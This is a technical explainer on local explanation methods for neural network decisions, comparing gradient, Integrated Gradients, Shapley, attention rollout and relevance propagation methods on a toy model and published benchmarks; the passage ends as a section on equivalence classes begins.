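# What local explanations of a neural network's decisions can and cannot establish

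## What a local explanation is and what people want from it

A local explanation is an account of why a trained model gave a particular output for a particular input. For example, if a neural network labels a comment offensive, the explanation might identify two words in the comment that led to the label, or a small edit that would change it. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that builds and tests these explanations, still disagree about what a sound one has to contain.

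People need local explanations because a network's behaviour rests on millions of learned numbers, and nobody can find the reason for a decision by reading them. Even the modest networks that do routine sorting have this problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) lists spam filtering, support triage and safety checks among the decisions that suit a dedicated classifier, which can answer in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a large language model typically takes half a second to five seconds. Many of these classifiers are transformers, the network design behind today's language models.

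### From an image or a sentence to a decision

A transformer works on a list of vectors, so its input must first be converted into that form. For images, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) did this by cutting each image into square patches, in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. An image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, each with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned matrix turns those values into the patch's embedding, the vector that represents the patch in the network. In the smallest version of the network, an embedding also has 768 numbers. The network then adds a learned vector for the patch's position to the embedding.

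Text is handled similarly. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a language model that splits a sentence into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000 and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each piece. A common word is often one piece, while a rarer one such as "deceitful" is split into several, including "eit". It matters for explanation that a pixel can be made slightly brighter but a word cannot be changed by a small amount. Only its embedding can, and the resulting vector may not correspond to any word.

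Next comes attention, the step that mixes information between positions. From each embedding the network computes a query, a key and a value, all three of them vectors, by multiplying with learned matrices. For position i it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position j, divides by the square root of the vectors' length d, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

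weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d)

The new vector at position i is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. If the scaled products for a three-piece sentence are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Serret (2026), in *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*, compares the operation to a database query that returns a weighted blend of the entries instead of the one that matches. Each layer computes several such blends in parallel. A small network then processes each position separately, and every step adds its result to its input. The smallest versions of the image model and BERT each have twelve of these layers, with 86 million and 110 million learned numbers respectively. By the last layer, the vector at any position may contain some information from the whole input.

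The decision comes from one vector. Both models put an extra token at the front of the list, called a classification token, which stands for no patch or word. After the last layer, a learned matrix turns that token's vector into one score per label, and the same exponential formula, called softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. Scores of 2 for "offensive" and 0 for "not offensive" become 0.88 and 0.12, and the model picks the label with the highest probability. A question about "the output" can therefore concern the scores, the probabilities or the label. For example, an edit that lowers the probability of "offensive" from 0.88 to 0.70 doesn't change the label.

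### Gradient, Jacobian and a model small enough to check

Many explanation methods start from partial derivatives. The partial derivative of an output with respect to one input number is the rate at which the output changes when only that number changes slightly. The gradient is the list of these rates for a single output. The Jacobian is the full table, with a row for each output and a column for each input number. For the image above and a classifier with 1,000 labels, it has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Computing one row takes little compute because a single backward pass through the network gives the rate for every pixel, as Chaszczewicz (2023) describes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* For text, the columns correspond to the numbers in the embeddings.

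A reader can check everything by hand with a much smaller model, f(x1, x2) = x1·x2. At the input (2, 1), the output is 2 and the gradient, (x2, x1), is (1, 2). Raising x1 by 0.1 changes the output to 2.1, and raising x2 by 0.1 instead changes it to 2.2, which matches the gradient. Because the model has only one output, its Jacobian at this input is the single row (1, 2).

Someone who asks why the output is 2 may want to know how sensitive it is to each input. The gradient answers that question, and by this measure x2 matters twice as much as x1. Someone who wants to know how much each input contributed needs a point of comparison, and the answer depends heavily on which one they choose. Compared with zero, each input gets credit for the whole output, because setting either one to 0 makes the output 0. The credits then add up to 4, although the output is only 2. Compared with (1, 1), x1 gets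 a credit of 1 and x2 gets none, because x2 already equals 1, even though the output is more sensitive to x2.

Other readings of the question have nothing to do with credit. One is which other inputs would also have given 2. There are infinitely many, including (1, 2) and (4, 0.5). Another is which facts about the input were enough to guarantee a 2. Here both values are needed, because x1 = 2 leaves the output open until x2 is known. At (0, 1), x1 = 0 would be enough to determine the output. A third is why the output was 2 and not 3. Possible answers are that x2 was not 1.5, that x1 was not 3, or that the input was not (2.4, 1.25). Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) note in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that such contrastive questions always have arbitrarily many answers, so choosing among them requires a criterion beyond correctness.

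One could also explain the output by saying that the model multiplies its inputs, and 2 times 1 is 2. That is a complete explanation of this model. For a network with 86 million learned numbers, the equivalent is a printout of all of them, which Mattioli and colleagues consider complete but incomprehensible to any human recipient. Any shorter explanation leaves something out, and the readings above differ in what they keep.

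*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) treats an explanation as a statistic of a function. Like an average, it reduces a complicated object to a few numbers, and it is useful only if people know which question those numbers answer. The question "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" passes this test, but "Which features are important?" does not, because the many methods meant to answer it give very different results and so cannot all be measuring the same thing. The small model supports this argument, since "important" covered at least three different sets of numbers at a single point.

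### Local and global

A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over all the inputs people mean to use it on. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives a loan example in which income may be enough to explain the decision on one applicant, yet have low relevance globally if the model's decisions depend on how income combines with other features.

*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) formally defines an explanation as a simple model that approximates the complicated one, either over the whole relevant input space (global) or within a chosen distance r of one input (local). For f at (2, 1), the natural simple model is the flat surface x1 + 2·x2 − 2, which has the same value and gradient as f at that point. It differs from the true output by exactly (x1 − 2)(x2 − 1), which never exceeds 0.005 within a distance of 0.1. But at (10, 10) the surface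 gives 28, while the true output is 100.

That definition is narrower than common usage, though. A list of other inputs that also give 2 is about the output at (2, 1), but it includes points very far away. "Local" is safest as a description of what someone is explaining, which is one output for one input, because the evidence may come from other inputs. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) describes a model that uses only features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is zero or below, and only features 3 and 4 when it is above zero. For an input where feature 6 is zero or below, the paper computes Shapley values, a popular way of dividing an output among features by averaging over many combinations of known and unknown ones. Features 3 and 4 generally receive credit even though the model ignored them for this input, and the amount grows with the probability that feature 6 is positive for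 other inputs. A reader who thought those scores described this one decision would be wrong about which features it used.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can also fail by being convincing but inaccurate. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the field its standard vocabulary for this. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. They credit earlier work for the contrast, including Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*. Herman had separated "descriptive" explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from "persuasive" ones, which give up some of that match to suit the user. Jacovi and Goldberg added a demand that researchers state which of the two they are testing, and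 that they test faithfulness without asking people whether an explanation looks right. They point out that people who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because the sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though every highlight would misrepresent the model's reasoning.

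Attention weights show how hard the distinction is to apply in practice. They are inside the model and look like a record of which words counted, so many researchers presented them as explanations. Chaszczewicz recounts the dispute that followed. Jain and Wallace took a model that answered "Where is Sandra?" from a text in which John and Sandra both go to the garden, and moved the attention from the word "garden" in Sandra's sentence to the same word in John's. The answer hardly changed. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that altering weights for one input at a time does not produce a working model that would use those weights. When they trained whole models to behave like the original but with different attention, the weights moved less than in Jain and Wallace's test. The dispute continues, partly because the two sides were testing slightly different things.

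It is also unclear whether an explanation should be faithful to a model's behaviour or to its internal steps. One program can compute x1·x2 by multiplying, and another by adding the logarithms of the inputs and then taking the exponential. For positive inputs their outputs are identical, so the two programs should get the same explanation if faithfulness concerns behaviour, but different ones if it concerns internal steps. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many published tests rely on the assumption, often unstated, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two programs are a counterexample, at least on positive inputs, if different arithmetic counts as different reasoning.

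Jacovi and Goldberg expected no method to pass every test, because an explanation simpler than its model loses some information. They proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and regions of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view of faithfulness and adds that a check on an explanation counts only if the explanation could have failed it.

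### The claims people rest on explanations

How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on its use. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation relative to its use, as information that helps a particular kind of recipient understand something in a given context and for a given goal. In practice, people's goals go well beyond understanding. Chaszczewicz cites a survey in which clinicians described explainability as "a means to justify their clinical decision-making". People use explanations as evidence for at least four kinds of claim.

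One thing people want from a local explanation is evidence that a model relies on a spurious cue. For example, a doctor might suspect that a network recognises pneumonia from a hospital's stamp in the corner of the scan. The doctor would need to show that the stamp affects the network's output and that it has no bearing on pneumonia. Altering or removing the stamp on many scans and recording the output can establish the first claim. The second is a medical claim that no examination of the model can establish. An explanation of the network's decision on one scan supports at most the first claim, and only for that scan.

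A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change. The evidence for an answer is a second input, close to the applicant's own, that the model has been shown to accept. It need not reveal anything about how the model works. But the change must be one the applicant can make, such as earning more rather than getting younger, and the lender must still be using the same model when the applicant returns. Bordt and colleagues stress that such an answer holds for one individual and may be wrong for another.

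To claim that a decision was lawful, someone needs a faithful account of the factors that went into it and a legal standard for which factors may count. An explanation's plausibility does not help support this claim and may do harm. Mattioli and colleagues warn of "fairwashed" explanations, which make an unfair model look fair through the simplification that every readable account requires. They add that much of what makes a decision unjust, such as where the data came from or who answers for errors, lies outside the model, so even a perfect explanation of the model would not cover it.

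The most ambitious claim is that a pattern exists in nature. One question people bring to explanations, according to Bordt and colleagues, is how certain genetic variants influence disease risk. A faithful explanation can establish that a model's predictions rise with a given variant, but showing that the disease does too requires biological data or experiments. Similarly, f certainly multiplies its inputs, but if someone had fitted it to measurements of crop yield, this would not show that water and fertiliser multiply each other's effect in a field.

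The literature contains four views on what makes a local explanation sound. In the most widely used view, the explanation is a saliency map, which scores each pixel, patch or word piece by its importance to the output. Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, instead look for the input's equivalence class, the connected set of embeddings to which the transformer gives the same output. Researchers with a background in logic ask for a condition on part of the input that guarantees the output regardless of the rest. Critics of all these methods, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argue that people should, where possible, build models that can be read from the start rather than try to recover reasons from the inputs of a finished black box.

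## Explanation as a score for each part of the input

Saliency methods are popular for good reasons. Computing the scores can take little computing time. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) shows that a method that works backward from the output needs about two forward passes and one backward pass through the network, however long the input is. Saliency methods also work on existing models, so a hospital that has bought a classifier doesn't need to retrain it. Some only vary the input, so they don't need access to the model's weights. Anyone can check the scores by deleting the highly scored parts of the input and seeing how the output changes, although such tests have problems of their own.

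Researchers can also derive the scores from stated requirements, called axioms. They need some such requirement because a prediction alone doesn't determine the scores. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that an input with d parts has d unknown scores but only one output, so infinitely many sets of scores add up to that output.

The choice of method now affects more than the picture a user sees, because some systems also use the scores to change a model's behaviour, and a wrong score can make that behaviour wrong. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) lists work that uses saliency scores to correct vision models that rely on spurious cues, and to steer what language models write. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses them to reduce invented content while a model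 is running.

### The gradient, and gradient times input

The simplest score is the gradient:

scoreᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

A pixel has three colour values, so it has three derivatives, and one early method kept the largest in absolute value. A word piece has hundreds of derivatives, one for each number in its embedding. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) add up the absolute values or squares of these derivatives. For the small model f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 at (2, 1), using absolute values gives scores of (1, 2).

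Gradient scores describe only the effect of tiny changes to the input, so they can miss an important input. For example, if a model returns the smaller of x and 1, its gradient at x = 2 is 0, because a slight change in x does not affect the output. Yet lowering x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Gradients also tend to be noisy in deep networks, and Achtibat and colleagues attribute the speckled look of gradient maps to this noise.

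Multiplying each derivative by the input's own value gives a different score:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For text, this score is the dot product of a word piece's embedding with its gradient. In a linear model such as 3·x1 + 2·x2, it recovers each input's contribution exactly. At (2, 1), the scores are 6 and 2, and the output is 8. For the small model it gives (2, 2), the same credits as the comparison with zero. That comparison is an example of leave-one-out, which removes one input at a time (here by setting it to 0) and records how far the output drops. Leave-one-out is easy to understand, and many researchers use it as a reference, but it counts a joint effect once for every input involved.

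### Integrated Gradients and the axioms

Wang and colleagues list the axioms that researchers most often ask for. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the output, or to the output minus the baseline output. Sensitivity requires a nonzero score for any input whose change alters the prediction, and a zero score for any input that never affects it. Implementation invariance requires two models that compute the same function to receive the same scores. Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of their scores. Symmetry requires two inputs to receive equal scores if they are interchangeable in the model, have equal values and have equal baseline values.

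The gradient breaks sensitivity in the example above, and gradient times input breaks completeness on the small model. Integrated Gradients repairs both faults by looking at the gradient along a whole path. It starts at a baseline b, moves in a straight line to the input x, and averages the gradient on the way:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα

The path from the baseline (0, 0) to (2, 1) runs through the points (2α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to x1 equals x2, which averages 0.5 along the path. Since x1 moves by 2, its score is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The derivative with respect to x2 equals x1, which averages 1, and x2 moves by 1, so its score is also 1. The two scores add up to the output.

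From the baseline (1, 0), the path runs through (1 + α, α). Along it, x2 still averages 0.5, but x1 averages 1.5, and both inputs move by 1, so the scores are (0.5, 1.5). They also add up to 2, because the output at both baselines is 0. The model and the input are unchanged, but x2 goes from being as important as x1 to being three times as important, because half of x1's value is already present in the new baseline.

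So the scores are relative to the chosen baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common options: all zeros, the average input, samples from the training data, or a purpose-made input such as a blurred copy of the image or a paraphrase of the sentence. Arras and colleagues left Integrated Gradients out of their comparison partly because this choice can change the results greatly, and a user who doesn't know the right answer has no way to tune it. With text, the points between a baseline and an embedding also usually match no word, so the method averages the model's behaviour over inputs that no real text could produce.

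Satisfying the axioms doesn't make scores useful, either. Wang and colleagues warn that the axioms are necessary but may not be sufficient for a meaningful explanation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for two small trained attention networks that compute the same function in a different order, as implementation invariance requires. But for BERT on film-review sentences, the method's scores had a correlation of −0.05 with leave-one-out scores.

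### Shapley values

A Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a payoff among players. SHAP, the best-known family of methods based on it, treats the parts of the input as players and the output as the payoff. Each part's score is the average amount it adds when it joins the others, over all the orders in which the parts could join:

scoreᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

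Here S runs over every set of parts that doesn't include i, and v(S) is the output when only the parts in S are known.

The small model's two inputs can join in two orders. From the baseline (0, 0), if x1 joins first, it adds nothing, because 2 × 0 is 0, and x2 then adds 2. If x2 joins first, it adds nothing and x1 then adds 2. The average over the two orders is (1, 1). From the baseline (1, 0), x2 adds 1 when it joins first and 2 when it joins second, so the average is (0.5, 1.5). Both results match Integrated Gradients, but the two methods don't agree for every model. For x1²·x2 at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5), while Integrated Gradients gives (0.67, 0.33) because the squared input has a steeper effect along the straight path.

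| Method | x1, x2 | Sum | What the scores measure at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 2 | not meaningful | How fast the output changes with a slight change in the input |
| Gradient times input | 2, 2 | 4 | For this model, how much output disappears if the input alone drops to 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 1, 1 | 2 | The input's share of the growth when both rise together from zero |
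| Integrated Gradients from (1, 0) | 0.5, 1.5 | 2 | The same share, starting where x1 is already 1 |
| Shapley values from (0, 0) | 1, 1 | 2 | What the input adds on average, over both orders of joining |
| Shapley values from (1, 0) | 0.5, 1.5 | 2 | The same average, starting where x1 is already 1 |

A less visible choice is what "known" means. Sarpong and Commey describe three versions of v(S). One puts fixed baseline values in place of the unknown parts, as above. Another draws replacements from a reference distribution, regardless of what is known. The third averages over only the cases in the data that agree with the known parts. If the features are independent, the last two give the same answer, but otherwise they can differ sharply. Suppose a model returns x1 and ignores x2, and the data contain only the points (0, 0) and (2, 1), equally often. With independent replacements, the scores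 at (2, 1) are (1, 0). With matching cases, they are (0.5, 0.5), because knowing x2 reveals x1. The second answer reasonably describes what an observer can learn about the output from each feature, but it gives half the credit to x2, which the model ignores.

The other problem is the amount of computation, because an image of 196 patches has 2¹⁹⁶ possible sets of patches, or about 10⁵⁹. KernelSHAP, a popular approximation, samples some of the sets and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. Achtibat and colleagues could run it on an image model, but it still needed too much computation for the larger language models they tested.

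With this many choices, it is normal for explanations to disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every saliency method makes assumptions, and want those assumptions stated with every published map.

### Attention weights and attention rollout

Everything so far applies to any differentiable model. Transformers offer another source of scores, the attention weights. The network computes these anyway, and they add up to 1 at each position. They are hard to use as scores for individual words because a twelve-layer network has twelve sets of them, and by the second layer each position already holds a mixture of words.

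Attention rollout deals with this by multiplying the layers' attention matrices together. In its simplest form, with A⁽ˡ⁾ as the matrix of weights in layer l,

Ã⁽ˡ⁾ = A⁽ˡ⁾ · Ã⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾

and the product starts from the identity matrix, in which each position contains only its own word. Suppose that in the first layer position 1 takes 0.5 from each of two words, while position 2 takes 0.2 from word 1 and 0.8 from word 2. In the second layer, position 1 takes 0.9 from itself and 0.1 from position 2. Word 1's share of position 1 is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.47, and word 2's share is 0.53. For a classifier, the scores are the shares in the classification token's row after the last layer.

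Rollout tracks how attention mixes positions and discards nearly everything else. A weight of 0.67 means that 67% of a word's value vector enters the blend, but if that vector is close to zero, the word contributes almost nothing. Rollout also ignores the small networks that process each position between attention steps. It does not depend on the label, so it gives the same map for "offensive" as for "not offensive". Achtibat and colleagues compared methods by removing parts of the input, first starting with the most important and then starting with the least important, and measuring the gap between the two output curves. On an image transformer, rollout scored 1.31, against 0.01 for random scores. On film reviews with the language model LLaMa 2, it scored −0.64, which is worse than random.

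The dispute over whether attention explains a model's decisions dates from 2019. Jain and Wallace found that they could change the attention weights with hardly any effect on the answer, and that the weights often disagreed with gradient-based scores, as Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues recount in *Revisiting LRP* (2025). You et al. credit Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply with clarifying when attention can be informative. They also cite a later finding that transformers can perform surprisingly well with fixed attention patterns that don't depend on the input, in place of learned ones. This suggests that much of a prediction depends on the value vectors and later layers, which attention weights leave out. Few researchers now present raw weights as a complete explanation, and later methods combine them with other information.

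### The relevancy method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf

In 2021 Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf published two versions of a method that makes rollout specific to a label. The later and simpler version works as follows:

1. Run the input forward and store every attention matrix A.
2. Choose a label and compute the gradient of its score with respect to every attention weight.
3. Multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative results to 0, and average over the parallel attention blends (the "heads") in the layer. Call the result Ā.
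4. Start with the identity matrix R and update it at each layer: R ← R + Ā·R.
5. Read the scores from the classification token's row of R.

Unlike rollout, this method uses the gradient, so an attention weight counts only if raising it would raise the score of the chosen label. The value vectors and later layers therefore affect the map indirectly. In step 3, the researchers' earlier version also used relevance scores from the next family of methods, but they found that the explanation was more faithful without them in some attention layers.

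One drawback of the method is that step 3 replaces negative values with 0. For example, a weight of 0.6 with a gradient of −2 gives −1.2, which becomes 0. A word whose only effect was to count strongly against the label therefore gets the same score as a word that had no effect. The scores also don't add up to the output, and for images the map is no finer than the grid of patches. The method was still a large improvement, with a score of 2.60 on the image transformer in Achtibat and colleagues' test and 1.61 on the film reviews.

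### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time, dividing it among the inputs of each operation. The amount a neuron receives is its relevance. The guiding principle is conservation: the total should stay the same from layer to layer, so that the final scores add up to the output. For a linear layer with zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, the standard rule divides relevance in proportion to contributions:

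Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)] · Rⱼ

The small number ε prevents division by zero. If a neuron with relevance 10 received contributions of 6 and −1, which total 5, the inputs get relevance scores of 12 and −2. The rule keeps negative evidence, unlike Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method. If the layer has a constant term b, that term receives part of the relevance, and the input scores fall short of the total by that amount.

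AttnLRP adds rules for the transformer operations that this rule doesn't cover. Each added rule comes from replacing an operation with a linear approximation and dividing up the result.

For a product, each of the N factors gets an equal share. At (2, 1) the small model's relevance of 2 becomes (1, 1). Achtibat and colleagues prove that for any product this equals the Shapley values from a zero baseline. In attention, the output O is the product of the weights A and the values V, so half of the relevance goes to each:

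R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ · Rⱼₚ / (2Oⱼₚ + ε)

The half that reaches the attention weights must then pass through the softmax. If xᵢ is a score going in and sᵢ the weight coming out, the rule is

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ · Σⱼ R(sⱼ))

Take the scores 2, 1 and 0, whose softmax weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and suppose that the largest weight receives a relevance of 1 and the others receive none. The scores then receive 0.67, −0.24 and 0, which total about 0.42, so more than half of the relevance is lost. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss because softmax gives nonzero weights even when every score is 0. Part of its output therefore isn't due to the scores, and the relevance for that part should go to a hidden constant. The remaining relevance is then divided equally between the queries and keys.

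Normalization layers divide a vector by a measure of its spread to keep the numbers in a workable range. A direct linear approximation fails for this step because its constant term absorbs nearly all the relevance. AttnLRP instead treats the spread as a fixed number and passes relevance straight through. It also passes relevance unchanged through any function with a single input and output.

As a result, AttnLRP covers every layer and retains negative evidence, so it accounts for far more of the network than rollout or the method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf. It also gives each internal neuron a relevance score, which researchers can check by changing the neuron's activation. When the language model Phi-1.5 completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic", AttnLRP identified a neuron in layer 17 that responds to texts about cold. Achtibat and colleagues switched that neuron off and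 strongly activated another associated with sweets, and the model then placed the bears in a candy store.

AttnLRP discards the curvature of every nonlinear step, so it doesn't record which inputs acted together. In the deletion test it scored 6.19 on the image transformer and 2.50 on the film reviews, the best score on both. On images, KernelSHAP scored 4.71 and Integrated Gradients 1.54. But the new attention rules contributed little to AttnLRP's result on images. An older variant of LRP without them scored 2.53, and rose to 6.06 when Achtibat and colleagues gave it the noise-reducing rule that AttnLRP uses for linear layers, which boosts positive weights by an adjustable factor γ. The attention rules made more difference in language models. On Wikipedia text, the older variant scored 7.85 and AttnLRP 10.93.

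### Revisions of relevance propagation in 2025 and 2026

That older variant comes from *XAI for Transformers* (2022), which identified attention and normalization as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. The variant treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. If x1 in the small model were an attention weight and x2 a value, it would give (0, 2) where AttnLRP gives (1, 1). Both sets of scores add up to the output, so conservation is no reason to prefer either one. Much of the recent work is about which to use.

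You et al. criticized the equal split. For x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), the output is 24. If a network first multiplies x1 by x2, the equal split gives 12 to that pair and 12 to x3, so the final scores are (6, 6, 12). If the network first multiplies x2 by x3, they are (12, 6, 6). This breaks implementation invariance, because the scores of x1 and x3 are swapped even though the function and its gradients are the same. The same happens with the two programs for x1·x2 that multiply directly or add logarithms. At (2, 1), AttnLRP's rules give (1, 1) for the direct program and (2, 0) for the other, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. The softmax rule has a similar weakness. Adding 1 to all three attention scores in the example above leaves the attention weights unchanged, but changes the relevances from 0.67, −0.24 and 0 to 1.00, −0.49 and −0.09.

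Someone who wants to explain the computation, and not only the function, may accept this. To measure how much it matters, You and colleagues trained the two small attention networks mentioned earlier on images of handwritten digits. The two networks' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79, so the order of multiplication changed the explanations but left them similar. They then compared both variants of LRP with leave-one-out on BERT. On short film-review sentences, holding attention fixed gave a correlation of 0.52 and AttnLRP only 0.22, with most of the difference arising in the middle and later layers. On full-length reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

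This favours the older variant only if leave-one-out is the right target. For the triple product, leave-one-out gives (24, 24, 24), which sums to three times the output. You et al. also note that masking words may produce inputs unlike those the model was trained on. On the short sentences, AttnLRP was slightly better by their deletion measure (0.83 against 0.79).

Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) give a stronger argument for fixed attention in *HiLRP*, where they measured how much relevance each variant preserves. AttnLRP's softmax rule preserved 0.29 of it, and the version with fixed attention preserved 0.82. On a standard image transformer, the softmax rule gave maps that located the object better, so they regard it as a way of enhancing contrast, not a division of the output. *Playing the Network Backward*, which describes gradients and several LRP rules as strategies in a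 two-player game over paths through the network, also fixes the attention. The drawback is that fixed attention explains the output given where the network attended, but not why it attended there. A word that matters only because it draws attention to another word gets no credit for doing so, just as x1 gets 0 in the small model even though setting it to 0 would remove the whole output.

Bakish and colleagues found another way that relevance gets lost. A transformer adds a position vector to each embedding, and earlier LRP methods scored only the word's part of the sum. If one coordinate holds 3 from the word and 1 from its position, and receives a relevance of 8, then 2 of that belongs to the position and is lost. Their method, PA-LRP, recovers this share and has rules for models that encode position inside the attention step instead. They report clear improvements over AttnLRP on images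 and text. The individual rules conserve relevance, but the final map doesn't, because it adds up only the positive amounts. PA-LRP also changes what a word's score means, because part of the score now belongs to the word's position.

The remaining revisions deal with the variety of networks, because each new type of layer used to require its own rule and code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) instead provides rules for 47 elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. These rules covered 99.92% of the steps in 15 different networks, including some for speech and some that aren't transformers, without any model-specific code.

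Many recent image transformers merge neighbouring patches as they process an image, and AttnLRP has no rule for merging. When Nishankar and colleagues applied it to five such networks anyway, the scores added up to 0 on four and to about three times the output on the fifth, so they no longer divided up the output. The maps still looked normal, and the highest-scoring pixel lay on the object in 80% to 98% of images. Users who judged the scores by appearance, or by the usual test of location, would have missed the failure.

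With HiLRP's rules for merging, the total no longer collapses or explodes. It is still far from exact at the level of pixels, where the scores add up to between 0.13 and 0.77 of the output, depending on the network. The factor γ also affects which parts of the image stand out, and no theory determines its value. This freedom to adjust LRP makes comparisons hard to interpret. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) found LRP the most faithful method on all three biological models it tested, but it had used the same kind of evaluation to choose the best combination of LRP rules for each model.

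### Whether one number per word can describe a transformer

All these methods return a single score per part of the input. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) argues that, for transformers, it is wrong in principle to read such scores as amounts. People tend to read them this way, expecting that removing a word with a score of 3 will lower the output by 3. An additive model gives every word a weight and adds the weights up. The paper proves that a transformer cannot compute such a function, except in trivial cases where the output is constant or depends only on the first word.

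The proof starts from the fact that attention weights add up to 1, so attention outputs an average of value vectors. If the input is one word repeated, all the value vectors are equal, and their average is the same for two copies as for ten. Everything after the attention step therefore receives the same input and gives the same output. But in an additive model, each extra copy of a word with a weight of 1 would raise the output by 1. The argument holds for any number of layers, because each layer passes identical vectors to the next.

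Real transformers differ from the one in the proof. They add position vectors, which in theory let the network tell two copies of a word from ten. BERT also includes its classification token in the average, and that token's share shrinks as the text grows. Leemann and colleagues argue that even with position vectors, a network of reasonable size couldn't learn to undo the averaging for every possible text. To test this on unmodified models, they generated texts from ten words with known weights, so that the true rule was additive, and trained several transformers on them. The transformers' output barely changed when they were given more repetitions of the word "perfect", but small networks without attention learned the rule well. The proof doesn't transfer directly to image models, because they always receive the same number of patches.

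The small model isn't additive either, yet (1, 1) is its correct set of Shapley values. These saliency scores fail when someone uses them to predict the output. They suggest that removing x1 would leave an output of 1, when it would leave 0. Leemann and colleagues have shown that transformers always have this problem to some degree, so a reader can't take a score as the amount by which the output would fall. The scores may still put the words in a sensible order.

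Their alternative, SLALOM, gives each word two numbers: a value v, which is the output the word would produce alone, and an importance s, which determines how much it counts next to others. The output, here the difference between the scores of the two labels, is a weighted average of the values:

F = Σᵢ αᵢ · v(tᵢ), with αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

The weights use the same formula as attention. Suppose "great" has a value of 2 and an importance of 1, and "the" has a value of 0.5 and an importance of −1. In "the great", the weight is 0.88 for "great" and 0.12 for "the", so the output is 1.82. An additive model with the same values would give 2.5. If the input contains only "great", the output stays at 2 however many times the word is repeated, as in the proof.

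To fit SLALOM, Leemann and colleagues query the trained model either with many random pairs of words, which is fast, or with copies of the actual text that lack some words, which is more accurate. When they removed up to ten words from a text, the more accurate version predicted the new output with up to 70% less error than the closest competitor. But in a deletion test, which depends only on the order of the scores, it tied with SHAP at 0.032. This fits the narrower reading of their theorem, that additive scores can rank words well and still be wrong about the size of each word's effect.

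SLALOM can't capture everything a transformer does with words, either. Its output always lies between the lowest and highest word values in the text. Suppose "good" has a positive value and "bad" a negative one. Then "not" needs a negative value for "not good" to get a negative output, but a positive value for "not bad" to get a positive one. Additive scores lead to the same contradiction. Fitting SLALOM to one text at a time usually avoids it, but the word values then hold only for that text.

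## Explanation as the set of inputs the model treats alike

Benfenati and colleagues study a transformer's response to an input by searching for other inputs that give the same output, which shows what can change without affecting it. This is like learning what a colour-blind person can see by finding pairs of colours that look the same to them. If a classifier assigns the same probabilities to a cat on grass and the same cat on a carpet, the change of floor had no effect. The explanation is a set of inputs instead of a list of scores, so it doesn't require choosing a baseline or deciding how to divide a joint effect.

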